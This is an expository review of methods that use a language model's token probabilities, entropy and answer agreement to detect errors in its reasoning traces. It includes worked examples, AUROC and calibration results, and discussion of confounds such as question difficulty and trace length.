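# Monitoring a language model's uncertainty as it reasons to catch errors

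## How uncertainty is measured while a model writes

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When given a mathematics problem or another question that takes several steps, most current models write out their intermediate working, called the reasoning trace, before stating a final answer. Traces often contain mistakes, and an early mistake tends to carry through to the end because every later line builds on it. Uncertainty monitoring is an attempt to catch such mistakes using the probabilities that the model already computes for the possible continuations at each point. These probabilities show whether one continuation was much more likely than the others or several were similarly likely.

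*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys a change in how engineers use confidence scores. Earlier work attached a score to a finished answer. Newer systems use the score during generation, for instance by going back to an earlier point when uncertainty jumps. This approach rests on three assumptions that each need their own evidence: that high uncertainty correlates with wrong answers, that it marks where the reasoning failed, and that intervening there improves the result.

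### From one token to a trace

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) formalize this process in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. Given the text so far, called the prefix, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token; sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. The program adds the token to the prefix and runs the model again. A reasoning trace of several thousand tokens therefore involves several thousand such choices, each depending on all the earlier ones. If the model writes "46" as the result of a multiplication when the correct answer is 48, the 46 becomes part of the input to every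 later prediction.

Surprisal measures the draw itself. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token it produced:

surprisal = −ln p(chosen token)

Token entropy measures the situation before the draw. It sums over every token v in the vocabulary:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Suppose the prefix ends in "12 × 4 =" and the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "48", 0.2 to "46" and 0.1 to "44". The surprisals of these tokens are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Entropy is their probability-weighted average, 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. Drawing "44" instead of "48" raises the surprisal from 0.36 to 2.30 but leaves the entropy at 0.80. With three options, entropy can range from 0, when one token has all the probability, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

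Surprisal and entropy can therefore differ. A token with probability 0.5 has a modest surprisal of 0.69 however the remaining probability is distributed, but the entropy is far higher when that remainder is spread over thousands of tokens than when it is all on one.

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure, called token confidence, which rises with certainty, while these measures rise with uncertainty. Its method, DeepConf, averages the negative log-probabilities of the k most probable tokens, whether or not the model produced them. When one token dominates, the others have tiny probabilities and therefore large negative log-probabilities, which raise the average. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a token confidence of 1.42, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08.

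None of these numbers measures error directly. Surprisal depends on both the model and the text, and *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) notes that different models give substantially different values, so a threshold tuned on one model may not work for another. High values can also occur where there is no error. In *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), entropy spikes on arithmetic word problems often fell on connectives such as "for", "since" and "given". A choice between "since" and "because" can produce high entropy even when the mathematics is the same either way.

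### From token scores to step scores

Most methods combine token scores over a longer stretch of text, because a monitor that reacted to every connective would be useless. The stretch is often a step, meaning a sentence, line or numbered item that the researchers treat as one unit of reasoning, and where they divide the steps also affects the result. The obvious ways to combine the scores are to take the mean or the maximum, and the choice can change which of two steps looks worse.

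The way token entropies are combined into a score for each step can change which step looks more suspect, even when the model's output is the same. Suppose one ten-token step has nine tokens with entropy 0.1 and one with 2.0, while in another step all ten tokens have entropy 0.5. The second step looks more suspect by its mean (0.5 against 0.29), but the first does by its maximum (2.0 against 0.5). A sliding window, which averages over a few neighbouring tokens at a time and keeps the highest average, falls between these two measures, and its result depends on the window's length. The first step looks worse with a window of three tokens (0.73 against 0.5), and the second does with a window of five (0.5 against 0.48).

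*ARES* (2025) gives the usual reason for using windows, which is that single-token fluctuations mostly reflect wording or local randomness, while sustained high entropy is more likely to reflect the reasoning. *GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses windows for the opposite reason, that a plain average over the step smooths too much. It keeps only the most uncertain windows or those at the start or end of the step.

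Another option is to multiply the token probabilities, which gives the model's probability for the whole step. *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable* (2026) compares this product with mean entropy and finds that mean entropy works better overall, while the product penalises any single low-confidence token. The product also penalises longer steps, since ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60 and forty multiply to 0.13.

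The same choices arise when scoring a whole trace. Fu and colleagues object to a plain average because a long confident stretch can hide a local breakdown, and because the average is not available until the trace is finished. They propose averaging token confidence over windows of, for example, 2,048 tokens, then scoring the trace by its least confident window, the least confident tenth of its windows, or its last stretch.

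The way token entropies are summarised can affect how well they identify wrong responses. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three summaries on the same 9,951 responses to competition mathematics problems. They measured how well each ranked wrong responses above right ones using AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The highest single entropy scored 0.677, the largest jump between neighbouring tokens 0.724, and the mean 0.746. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports the reverse order for the maximum (0.724) and the mean (0.706) on grade-school problems with another model, but the intervals overlap so widely that this order may be due to chance. For agents, models that carry out tasks over many actions, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the choice of summary can matter more than the choice of uncertainty method.

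A summary can also reflect something unrelated to confidence, such as the length of the trace. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested the lowest-window score on 8,000 traces from a small reasoning model. Token confidence drifts slowly up and down, and a longer trace gives it more chances to drift low, so the minimum falls with length whether or not the reasoning has gone wrong. On competition problems, ranking the traces from shortest to longest did better (0.715) than the confidence score (0.585), and the confidence score fell to chance once Mallappa removed the effect of length. Many of the traces were also shorter than a single window, so their lowest-window score was the same as their mean. Length alone also beat every entropy summary in *The Alignment Tax*, at 0.849.

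### Signals about the answer, and what each signal needs

Surprisal and token entropy measure uncertainty about the next token, which is rarely what people care about. Other signals are meant to measure uncertainty about the answer.

Answer entropy applies the entropy formula to a model's final answers. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Zhao (2026) pauses the model after each step, samples five continuations from that prefix, and counts how often each answer appears. Five identical answers give an entropy of 0, a split of three, one and one gives 0.95 nats, and five different answers give 1.61 nats, the maximum for five samples.

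A monitor can make the model give a trial answer before its reasoning has ended, for instance by inserting the marker that closes the reasoning. It can then measure the answer's probability, or check whether the answer changes from step to step. Grünefeld and colleagues do something similar, scoring how probable the model's eventual answer already was at each point of the trace. Their score can only be computed once the eventual answer is known, so a live monitor has to use a trial answer instead.

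Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes in its text. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asks the model for two percentages after every step, one for that step and one for all the steps so far. The second should fall as the model adds steps. For example, if each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being valid given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are valid is about 60%.

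These signals differ in how much access to the model a monitor needs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, divide methods into white-box ones, which use probabilities or other internal quantities, and black-box ones, which use only the text. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, make the same division and also compare methods by how much computation they need. Among methods that need no training, the main difference in computation is between those that use a single pass and those that sample repeatedly.

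| Signal | What the monitor needs | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | Probability of each token produced | Almost none |
| Token entropy | Probabilities over the whole vocabulary | Almost none |
| Gradient-based uncertainty | The model's parameters | A backward pass at every token |
| Answer entropy | Text only, plus the ability to resume from a prefix | Several continuations per step |
| Trial answer | The ability to interrupt and resume; probabilities if the monitor scores the answer | One short continuation per check |
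| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens per step |

The gradient-based measure is the most demanding in Grünefeld and colleagues' study. It measures how much a token's probability would change if the model's parameters shifted slightly, and it predicted correctness a little worse than the measures that need only probabilities. Token entropy comes out too low when it is calculated from logs that omit the less probable tokens. Mallappa's logs, for example, held only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. The error is largest where the distribution is flat. Answer entropy avoids these problems but requires generating more text. With five continuations per step, an eight-step trace needs forty continuations.

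### What the monitor is supposed to predict

An uncertainty score is hard to interpret without a defined outcome for it to predict. Most studies use it to predict whether the final answer is wrong, because a program can check the answer against a reference and each trace gets exactly one label.

The first wrong step is harder to label. Theron defines it as the earliest logically invalid step, and finding it takes a human reader or a grading model checked against human judgements. Faulty steps and wrong answers don't always occur together. Theron's grader found 2,017 traces with a faulty step, and 231 of them still reached the right answer. In another 32 traces, the answer was wrong but the grader found no faulty step.

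A monitor might instead try to detect whether the prefix, meaning all the steps so far, contains an error. Every step from the first error onward then counts as bad, even if the step itself is valid. Suppose a model writes 12 × 4 = 46 in step 3, then subtracts 6 to get 40 in step 4. The subtraction is correct, but it starts from a wrong number. Low uncertainty at step 4 is therefore correct if the score applies only to that step, but a miss if it applies to the whole prefix. Theron points out that studies that don't distinguish the two mark valid deductions as monitoring failures.

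A working system needs to identify the cases where intervening would help. Some failing traces cannot be rescued because the model cannot solve the problem from any starting point, and others would have recovered without intervention. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) makes this point in its title.

Evidence that a measure of uncertainty predicts one target does not establish that it predicts another. Ding and colleagues show that entropy is higher in wrong responses, and they run separate experiments to test whether it can also be used to find good places to revise.

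### Ranking, calibration and precision

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a score ranks errors above non-errors. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspect score than a randomly chosen non-error. Suppose two wrong steps score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct steps score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where a higher score is more suspect. The wrong step scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one correct step, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

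The result depends on which pairs are compared. If a study pools easy and hard problems, a score can do well just by detecting hard problems, so Mallappa compares only traces that answer the same question. Position can also inflate results when the target is a prefix that has gone wrong, because the bad steps are then concentrated towards the end of each trace. In Theron's data, counting steps alone reached AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.74. Comparing only steps at the same position removes that advantage.

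Confidence scores are well calibrated when they match accuracy, so that about 80% of cases scored at 80% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error. It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of cases grouped by confidence, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

Good ranking and good calibration are close to independent. A monitor that gave every trace a 63% chance of success, on a set where 63% succeed, would have perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. Zhao used four formulas to turn the average log-probability of a trace's first step into a confidence between 0 and 1. All four ranked the traces in the same order, but their calibration errors ranged from 0.133 to 0.265. One formula gave all 300 traces a confidence between 0.802 and 0.818. Since 63% of the answers were right, its error of 0.186 is mostly the gap between that narrow range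 and 0.63, which reflects the formula and almost nothing about the model.

Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem in choosing between traces. Methods that are well calibrated across a whole benchmark often do poorly at telling right traces from wrong ones on a single question, which is what choosing between them requires.

What a score is calibrated against also matters. Zhao had no labels for individual steps, so he compared step scores with whether the final answer was correct. He says this tests how well the scores predict eventual success and does not show whether a given step was correct.

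Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of errors that set off an alarm. Precision depends heavily on how common errors are, which AUROC does not reflect. If 5 of 100 steps are wrong, a monitor that catches 80% of wrong steps and falsely flags 20% of sound ones will raise 4 correct alarms and 19 false ones, a precision of 17%. Treated as a score with two values, the monitor's flag has an AUROC of 0.80, which would be a good result in most papers in this field. If 50 of the 100 steps were wrong, the same monitor would raise 50 alarms and 40 would be right. For half its alarms to be right when only 5 steps are wrong, it would have to cut its false flags from 20% of sound steps to about 4%.

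Success at predicting wrong answers is weak evidence that a method can find wrong steps, partly because individual wrong steps can be much rarer than wrong answers. In Zhao's set of 300 problems, 111 final answers were wrong, so even an alarm that went off at random would be right 37% of the time.

Whether 17% is good enough depends on what an alarm sets off. Let r be the gain in the chance of a correct answer when the system intervenes on a real error, and d the loss when it intervenes on sound reasoning. With precision π, the expected change per alarm is πr − (1 − π)d, which is positive only when

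π > d / (r + d)

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents* derives the same ratio as a threshold on how often an agent fails, below which intervening does more harm than good. Theron measured both quantities for one intervention, inserting a low confidence rating after a step, in four models and under two sets of instructions. The break-even precision ranged from 20.5% to 81.4%, though the lowest figure is uncertain because it depends on a loss that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A monitor with 4 correct alarms out of 23 (17.4%) falls below all eight thresholds, but its AUROC would not show this.

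## Predicting a wrong answer from token-level uncertainty

The claim that uncertainty predicts a wrong answer is the easiest of the three to test. Researchers have a model solve many problems, record its token probabilities, and compare the traces that led to right and wrong answers. On mathematics problems, the AUROCs mostly fall between 0.65 and 0.85. Some of that success probably comes from the difficulty of the questions rather than the reasoning itself, because hard questions tend to produce longer traces, higher uncertainty and more wrong answers.

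### Uncertainty trace profiles

Grünefeld and colleagues treated the uncertainty of successive tokens as a time series and tested whether its shape differs between right and wrong answers. They calculated three measures at every token: token entropy; p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token the model chose; and the gradient-based measure of how sensitive p is to the model's parameters. The second measure peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5.

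Entropy and p(1 − p) can rank uncertainty differently. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25, but entropy is only 0.69 nats. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.15 and a thousand others share the rest equally, p(1 − p) drops to 0.13 while entropy rises to about 6.3 nats.

They calculated each measure for the next token and for the answer the model eventually gave, which produced six time series per trace. They summarised each series with five numbers: its means over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how well that line fits. The resulting 30 numbers are the trace's uncertainty profile.

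The researchers then trained two kinds of classifier to predict from the profile whether the answer was right. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the 30 numbers, and gradient boosting combines many small decision trees. The researchers tested each classifier on a fifth of the traces, held out from training. Because they trained a separate classifier for each model and dataset, the results don't show whether a classifier trained on one model would work on another.

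The five models were small by current standards, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They solved grade-school word problems from GSM8K and short logic problems from ProntoQA, using greedy decoding. The researchers dropped traces that never reached an answer, which removed about 10% of the samples for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, the two models trained specifically to write long reasoning. The table also includes Self-Certainty, an earlier confidence score that needs no training.

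| Model | GSM8K, logistic | GSM8K, boosting | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, logistic | ProntoQA, boosting | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.533 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.787 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.476 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.775 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.639 | 0.615 |
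| Qwen 3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.665 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.551 | 0.611 |

The best result was 0.807, for Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K. The same model scored 0.519 on ProntoQA, close to guessing, and Llama 3.2 did little better at 0.550. Grünefeld and colleagues note that GSM8K is old enough that it was probably in the models' training data, while ProntoQA may be less familiar. The scores may also differ because ProntoQA questions have true-or-false answers, so a weak model can often be right by luck, which no measure of its uncertainty could predict.

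Much of the predictive power comes from five of the 30 numbers, the ones that describe next-token entropy. On their own, these five scored 0.788 for Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, against 0.807 for the full profile. For Llama 3.1 on ProntoQA, they scored slightly higher than the full profile (0.811 against 0.799). The other 25 numbers helped most for DeepSeek R1 on GSM8K, where they raised the score from 0.703 to 0.786. The gradient-based measure was the best single next-token measure for three of the five models on GSM8K, although its highest score was slightly below entropy's highest.

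Wrong traces were generally more uncertain throughout, and their uncertainty usually fell less as the trace went on. The paper's abstract and detailed analysis both report this smaller decline, although one sentence in its discussion reports the opposite. The decline was closer to a straight line for right traces in Llama 3.1, but for wrong traces in the two reasoning models. The gradient-based measure of the eventual answer, however, was lower for wrong answers. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer may resemble the training data more closely than the steps leading to it do.

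A live monitor could not use the answer-directed half of the profile, which requires the eventual answer. Leaving it out lowers performance only slightly. Logistic regression on next-token measures alone scored between 0.722 and 0.787 on GSM8K.

The slope and the late mean also depend on where the trace ends, but a monitor can recalculate them for the text so far. When Grünefeld and colleagues did this, the best AUROC at the 300th token was 0.801. They took this as a sign that errors can be detected early, but solutions to grade-school problems are often a few hundred tokens long, so 300 tokens may cover most of the trace for some of these models.

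### TokUR and the two sources of uncertainty

A model can be uncertain about the next token because several continuations are equally good (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it has not learned which one is right (epistemic uncertainty). In principle, only epistemic uncertainty should indicate a likely mistake, so separating the two might give a better monitor.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, separate them by adding small random noise to some of the model's weights, specifically in the attention layers, which control how each token draws on earlier text. Each draw of noise gives a slightly different copy of the model. If the copies predict different tokens, the original model's preference was fragile. At each token the method calculates:

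total uncertainty = entropy of the copies' average prediction

aleatoric uncertainty = average of the copies' entropies

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

Suppose one copy gives "46" a probability of 0.9 and "48" a probability of 0.1, and another gives the reverse. Each copy has an entropy of 0.33 nats. Their average prediction is 0.5 for each token, with an entropy of 0.69, so epistemic uncertainty is 0.37. If both copies had given 0.5 to each token, total uncertainty would still be 0.69, but all of it would be aleatoric.

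The experiments used two noisy copies at a time, while the unmodified model wrote the text. TokUR scores a response by adding up the uncertainty of all its tokens. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this total had an AUROC of 0.810 on GSM8K, 0.825 on the 500 competition problems of MATH500 and 0.853 on 5,000 harder problems from the DeepScaleR collection.

On MATH500, Llama 3.1 solved 48.6% of the problems overall and 74.0% of the half on which it was most certain, which implies that it solved 23.2% of the other half. If a monitor flagged the less certain half, about 77% of the flagged answers would be wrong, and they would include about three quarters of all the wrong answers.

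Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty helped little. For both Llama models, aleatoric and total uncertainty had AUROCs within 0.001 of each other on all three benchmarks, and epistemic uncertainty alone scored between 0.033 lower and 0.004 higher than the total. The noise didn't add much either. Summing the ordinary surprisal of every token, with no noisy copies, gave an AUROC of 0.814 on MATH500 with Llama 3.1, about 0.01 below TokUR, and the gap was similar on the other benchmarks.

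TokUR had a larger lead on three kinds of logic puzzle. Its total uncertainty scored between 0.58 and 0.71, while no competing method scored above 0.51. However, the surprisal score was averaged over tokens while TokUR's was summed, so the lead might come from the summing. On HumanEval, a test of writing code, TokUR scored slightly lower than DeepConf (0.632 against 0.636).

### Self-Certainty, DeepConf and circuit-based verification

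Self-Certainty measures how far the model's prediction is from treating all tokens as equally likely. For a vocabulary of V tokens, *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) gives a formula that works out to:

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ ln(V · p(v))

Self-Certainty is 0.32 for probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and 1.98 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. These values equal the token confidences from the DeepConf example, 1.42 and 3.08, minus ln 3. The two scores are therefore almost the same measure, except that DeepConf uses only the most probable tokens and Self-Certainty uses the whole vocabulary.

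*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) introduced Self-Certainty and uses it to choose among several responses to the same question. It reports that competing measures gave longer responses higher confidence, while Self-Certainty stayed largely the same regardless of length. Predicting which of many different questions a model got wrong is a separate task.

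Published scores for Self-Certainty on that task vary widely. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, Grünefeld and colleagues report 0.491, slightly worse than guessing, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.806. For Llama 3.2, the figures are 0.566 and 0.734. The prompt, the choice of problems or the tokens included in the score might account for the gap. Grünefeld and colleagues say their profiles improve on Self-Certainty by up to 59%, but that figure compares 0.783 with their own 0.491, and there would be no improvement over Zhang and colleagues' 0.806.

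In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DeepConf scored 0.833 on GSM8K with Llama 3.1, ahead of TokUR's 0.810. TokUR led on the harder problems, with 0.825 against 0.719 on MATH500.

Circuit-based verification uses the model's internal computation instead of its output probabilities. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds an attribution graph for each reasoning step, which maps the internal features that contributed to the output and the connections between them. It then trains a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones by the structure of their graphs. The signs of error differed between kinds of task. Changing individual features identified from the graphs corrected some faulty reasoning.

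Grünefeld and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.702 for this method with Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, compared with 0.783 for their profiles. The two scores may not be directly comparable, because the circuit method evaluates single steps, while the profiles are used to predict whether the final answer is correct.

### Dynamic instability

Averages can miss a brief breakdown, so Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, scored each trace by its single most unstable moment. At each token t they added two quantities:

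I(t) = D(t) + H(t)

H is token entropy. D uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the prediction changed since the previous token. The divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and 0.69 when they have no token in common. The trace's instability score is its highest value of I. A monitor needs only the 50 most probable tokens at each position.

On the first 300 problems of the GSM8K test set, the score had an AUROC of 0.681 for a Qwen model and between 0.657 and 0.741 for Llama 3.2, depending on the temperature. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.643 to 0.714 across six models. It ranged from 0.568 to 0.675 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. For most models, the AUROC on HotpotQA was identical when Chen and colleagues used only the first 50 tokens, probably because the prompt asked for a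 short, direct answer, so there was little reasoning to monitor.

The evidence that instability adds anything to entropy is weak. For Llama 3.2 with greedy decoding, the combined score was 0.657 (95% confidence interval 0.553 to 0.756), compared with 0.650 for the highest entropy alone and 0.511 for the largest change in prediction alone. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the recorded distributions of each trace before calculating the combined score, it fell only to 0.652. If the score depended on the model becoming unstable at a particular point, shuffling should have lowered it more.

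Accuracy may also depend on when the peak comes. In a separate run of 100 traces, answers were right 46% of the time when the peak came in the first quarter of the trace and 14% of the time (two of 14) when it came in the second half, though 14 traces is a small sample. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early disturbance leaves the model time to recover. When they looked for the peak only in the first 50 tokens, accuracy was still lower for later peaks (54%, 47% and 28%).

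The relationship reversed on ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, where the AUROC was 0.054. Llama 3.2 got only about 8 of 300 questions right under the study's answer format, and those few had unusually high instability. Chen and colleagues call most of the errors "stable but wrong" because the model made them without visible disturbance. The exact AUROC means little with so few right answers, but a threshold that worked on GSM8K would have been more likely to flag a right answer here than a wrong one.

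### Is it only difficulty?

A monitor can reach an AUROC of 0.81 just by identifying which questions are hard. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly in an easy half and 30% in a hard half. A score that is high for every hard question and low for every easy one has an AUROC of 0.81, counting ties as half. This score could be calculated before the model starts reasoning, and it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one on the same question.

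The clearest way to rule this out is to compare several traces for the same question, as Mallappa did. Grünefeld and colleagues could not make this comparison, because greedy decoding gives one trace per question. TokUR's main tests and most of the instability results have the same limitation.

Zhang and colleagues ran a looser test. They sorted 5,500 questions into 11 levels by how many times out of ten a Qwen model failed on each, then had Llama 3.2 answer them. TokUR still did better than chance within every level, although it was less reliable on the harder ones. Difficulty is not the whole explanation, then, but some differences in difficulty remained within each level because Llama may often fail on a question that Qwen usually gets right.

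The same paper also tested these scores for choosing among responses to a single question. Llama 3.1 wrote many responses to each MATH500 problem, and the researchers kept the most certain tenth of 16 of them, which is one or two responses. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave 52.4% accuracy and choosing by average surprisal gave 50.9%, compared with 48.6% for a single greedy answer. Self-Certainty gave only 44.0%, even though its AUROC across questions was 0.764. Random sampling may have made the individual responses worse than the greedy one, so the true benefit of choosing could be larger. Still, a score that ranks questions well can be much weaker at ranking responses to one question.

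### Is it only length?

Trace length is comparable to most of these scores at predicting wrong answers. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models on ten datasets, mostly of factual and multiple-choice questions. Answers that followed longer traces were wrong more often, and length predicted errors about as well as the models' stated confidence. For one 32-billion-parameter model, length had an average AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.744 for the probability of the whole sequence.

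Grünefeld and colleagues did not report how well length alone would predict errors in their data. Zhang and colleagues did, and they also tested what happens when a score is a sum over tokens rather than an average. The results for Llama 3.2 (1B) show how much depends on this choice:

| Score | MATH500, average | MATH500, sum | GSM8K, average | GSM8K, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.554 | 0.794 | 0.690 | 0.737 |
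| TokUR, total uncertainty | 0.571 | 0.806 | 0.709 | 0.751 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.712 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 0.344 |
| DeepConf | 0.718 | 0.258 | 0.757 | 0.388 |
| Length alone | | 0.763 | | 0.657 |

Summing uncertainty over tokens tends to give longer traces higher scores, so the sum reflects length as well as uncertainty. On MATH500, TokUR's sum scored only 0.043 higher than length, and its average was not far above chance, so the sum was probably detecting mostly length. Self-Certainty and DeepConf measure confidence, so summing them gives the highest confidence to the longest traces, which tend to be wrong. With its sign reversed, the sum of Self-Certainty scores 0.762, almost the same as length.

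The evidence for uncertainty is stronger on GSM8K, where the average TokUR score (0.709) and every other average in the table beat length (0.657). On MATH500, the averages for Self-Certainty and DeepConf were also well above chance but below length. An average can still be related to length indirectly, as Mallappa found for DeepConf's lowest-window score, so these results don't fully separate uncertainty from length.

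Researchers disagree about where the length signal comes from. Devic and colleagues found it only in models trained for reasoning and concluded that this training creates it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On MATH-500, length scored between 0.838 and 0.929 across eight models, and the means for reasoning models (0.872) and the others (0.878) were nearly the same. The 2026 team had preregistered the opposite prediction. They attribute the disagreement to the questions, since length varies widely in competition mathematics and barely at all on the datasets Devic and colleagues used. In the 2026 study, length scored as low as 0.521 on multiple-choice questions and as high as 0.965 on open-ended mathematics.

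Difficulty explains part of the link between length and errors, but probably not all of it. Devic and colleagues found that length still predicted errors better than chance among questions that GPT-4o rated as similarly difficult. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares each response's length with the typical length of correct responses to the same question. Length made little difference on questions that the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed. On questions that it solved some of the time, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the typical length and fell as responses got shorter or longer than that. A monitor that treats shorter responses as safer would therefore miss those that are wrong because they stopped too soon.

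Devic and colleagues also tested whether length predicts wrong answers because of how models are trained. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its length, which encourages longer wrong answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a version that removes this division. Length became slightly more predictive in both cases, with its average AUROC rising from 0.558 to 0.585 and 0.591, so the division cannot be the main cause.

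Their preferred explanation is that length partly reflects uncertainty. Reasoning models often write words such as "maybe" and "wait" at points where token entropy is high and the text could continue in several ways. Longer traces contain more of these points. Counting occurrences of the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy predicted errors about as well as length did (0.738 against 0.728). If a model writes more because it keeps reaching such points, controlling for length also removes some of the uncertainty signal being tested.

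*U-Space* (2026) avoids this problem with an experiment that changes the length directly. It pads the reasoning for 24 short factual questions with text that should not affect the model's certainty, while keeping each question and answer fixed. The uncertainty scores still changed, and some moved in opposite directions because they combine tokens differently. At least part of the relationship between these scores and length therefore comes from how the scores are calculated. However, the sample is small, and short factual questions are unlike long mathematical reasoning.

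### What correlations over whole traces cannot show

Each trace in these studies has one label, right or wrong, so the results do not show where the reasoning failed. Uncertainty might rise at the mistake, rise only later when the mistake leads to awkward numbers, or be high from the first token because the question is hard. These patterns could all give the same AUROC, but they would need different monitors. In the last case, going back to the most uncertain token would be no better than going back to a random one.

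In an example from Grünefeld and colleagues, Qwen 3 misread a probability question about a die, and its uncertainty rose at about the point where it committed to the wrong interpretation. But the largest peaks were at the start of the trace and at the heading of the final answer, and they also appeared in a correct trace.

A correlation also cannot show that intervening would help. The profile and instability studies limited the length of traces but never stopped or redirected one because its uncertainty was high, so they have no data on what would have happened if the model had been made to backtrack at, say, token 300.

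## Answer entropy from step to step, and a preregistered replication

Answer entropy depends only on the answers a model reaches when it continues from a given prefix, unlike the token-level measures in trace profiles. Zhao measured it after every step and proposed, as a simple test, that a trace is more likely to be right if its answer entropy never rises. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, confirmed this in a preregistered replication but found that the entropy after the last step usually predicts errors better.

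### Five continuations after every step

Zhao had a model write one trace per problem at a low temperature (0.1), with a limit of 512 tokens. A program split the trace at the model's step labels ("Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on), or at blank lines or sentence ends if there were no labels. The five continuations from each prefix could be up to 150 tokens long. Zhao sampled them at a higher temperature (0.7) because at a very low one they would tend to agree even when the model was unsure. The program took the final number in each continuation as its answer.

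Suppose that after step 1, three continuations answer 18 and two answer 12. The answer entropy is

H = −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67 nats

If four of the five continuations answer 18 after step 2 and all five do after step 3, the entropy falls to 0.50 and then to 0. In another trace, the answers might split three, one and one after step 2 and all agree after step 3, so the entropy rises from 0.67 to 0.95 and then falls to 0. Both sequences fall by 0.67 in total, but only the first falls at every step.

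Zhao calls the first sequence monotone, meaning that no step raises the entropy by more than 0.01 nats. A trace whose continuations all agree from the start (0, 0, 0) therefore also counts as monotone, although its entropy never falls. Zhao compared this yes-or-no test of shape with the total fall (the first entropy minus the last) and with the number of rises.

### Zhao's results

In a pilot on 300 GSM8K problems with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, answer entropy fell steadily in 221 traces. Of these, 68.8% reached the right answer, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The total drop in entropy was almost unrelated to correctness, with a rank correlation of −0.06. Zhao concluded that the shape of the entropy sequence predicts correctness but the size of the drop does not.

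The evidence is stronger for the shape of the trace than for the total fall. Zhao retested the shape on the full GSM8K test set, where steadily falling traces were right 93.2% of the time and the others 81.7%, and on MATH-500, where the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. Mistral, a model from another family, gave 72.3% and 37.6% on 300 GSM8K problems. The result for the total fall comes only from the pilot, which also looks unusual. Qwen got 63% of the pilot's problems right but about 89.5% of the full test set. That difference is too large to come from a random choice of 300 problems, so something else probably differed between the runs. In three further runs of 300 problems with different random seeds, steadily falling traces beat the others by 5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 points, all well below the pilot's 21.9.

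A monitor that flagged every trace with a rise in answer entropy would have caught 42 of the 111 wrong answers in the pilot, and 53% of its alarms would have been correct. On the full GSM8K set, where wrong answers were rarer, only 18% of its alarms would have been correct.

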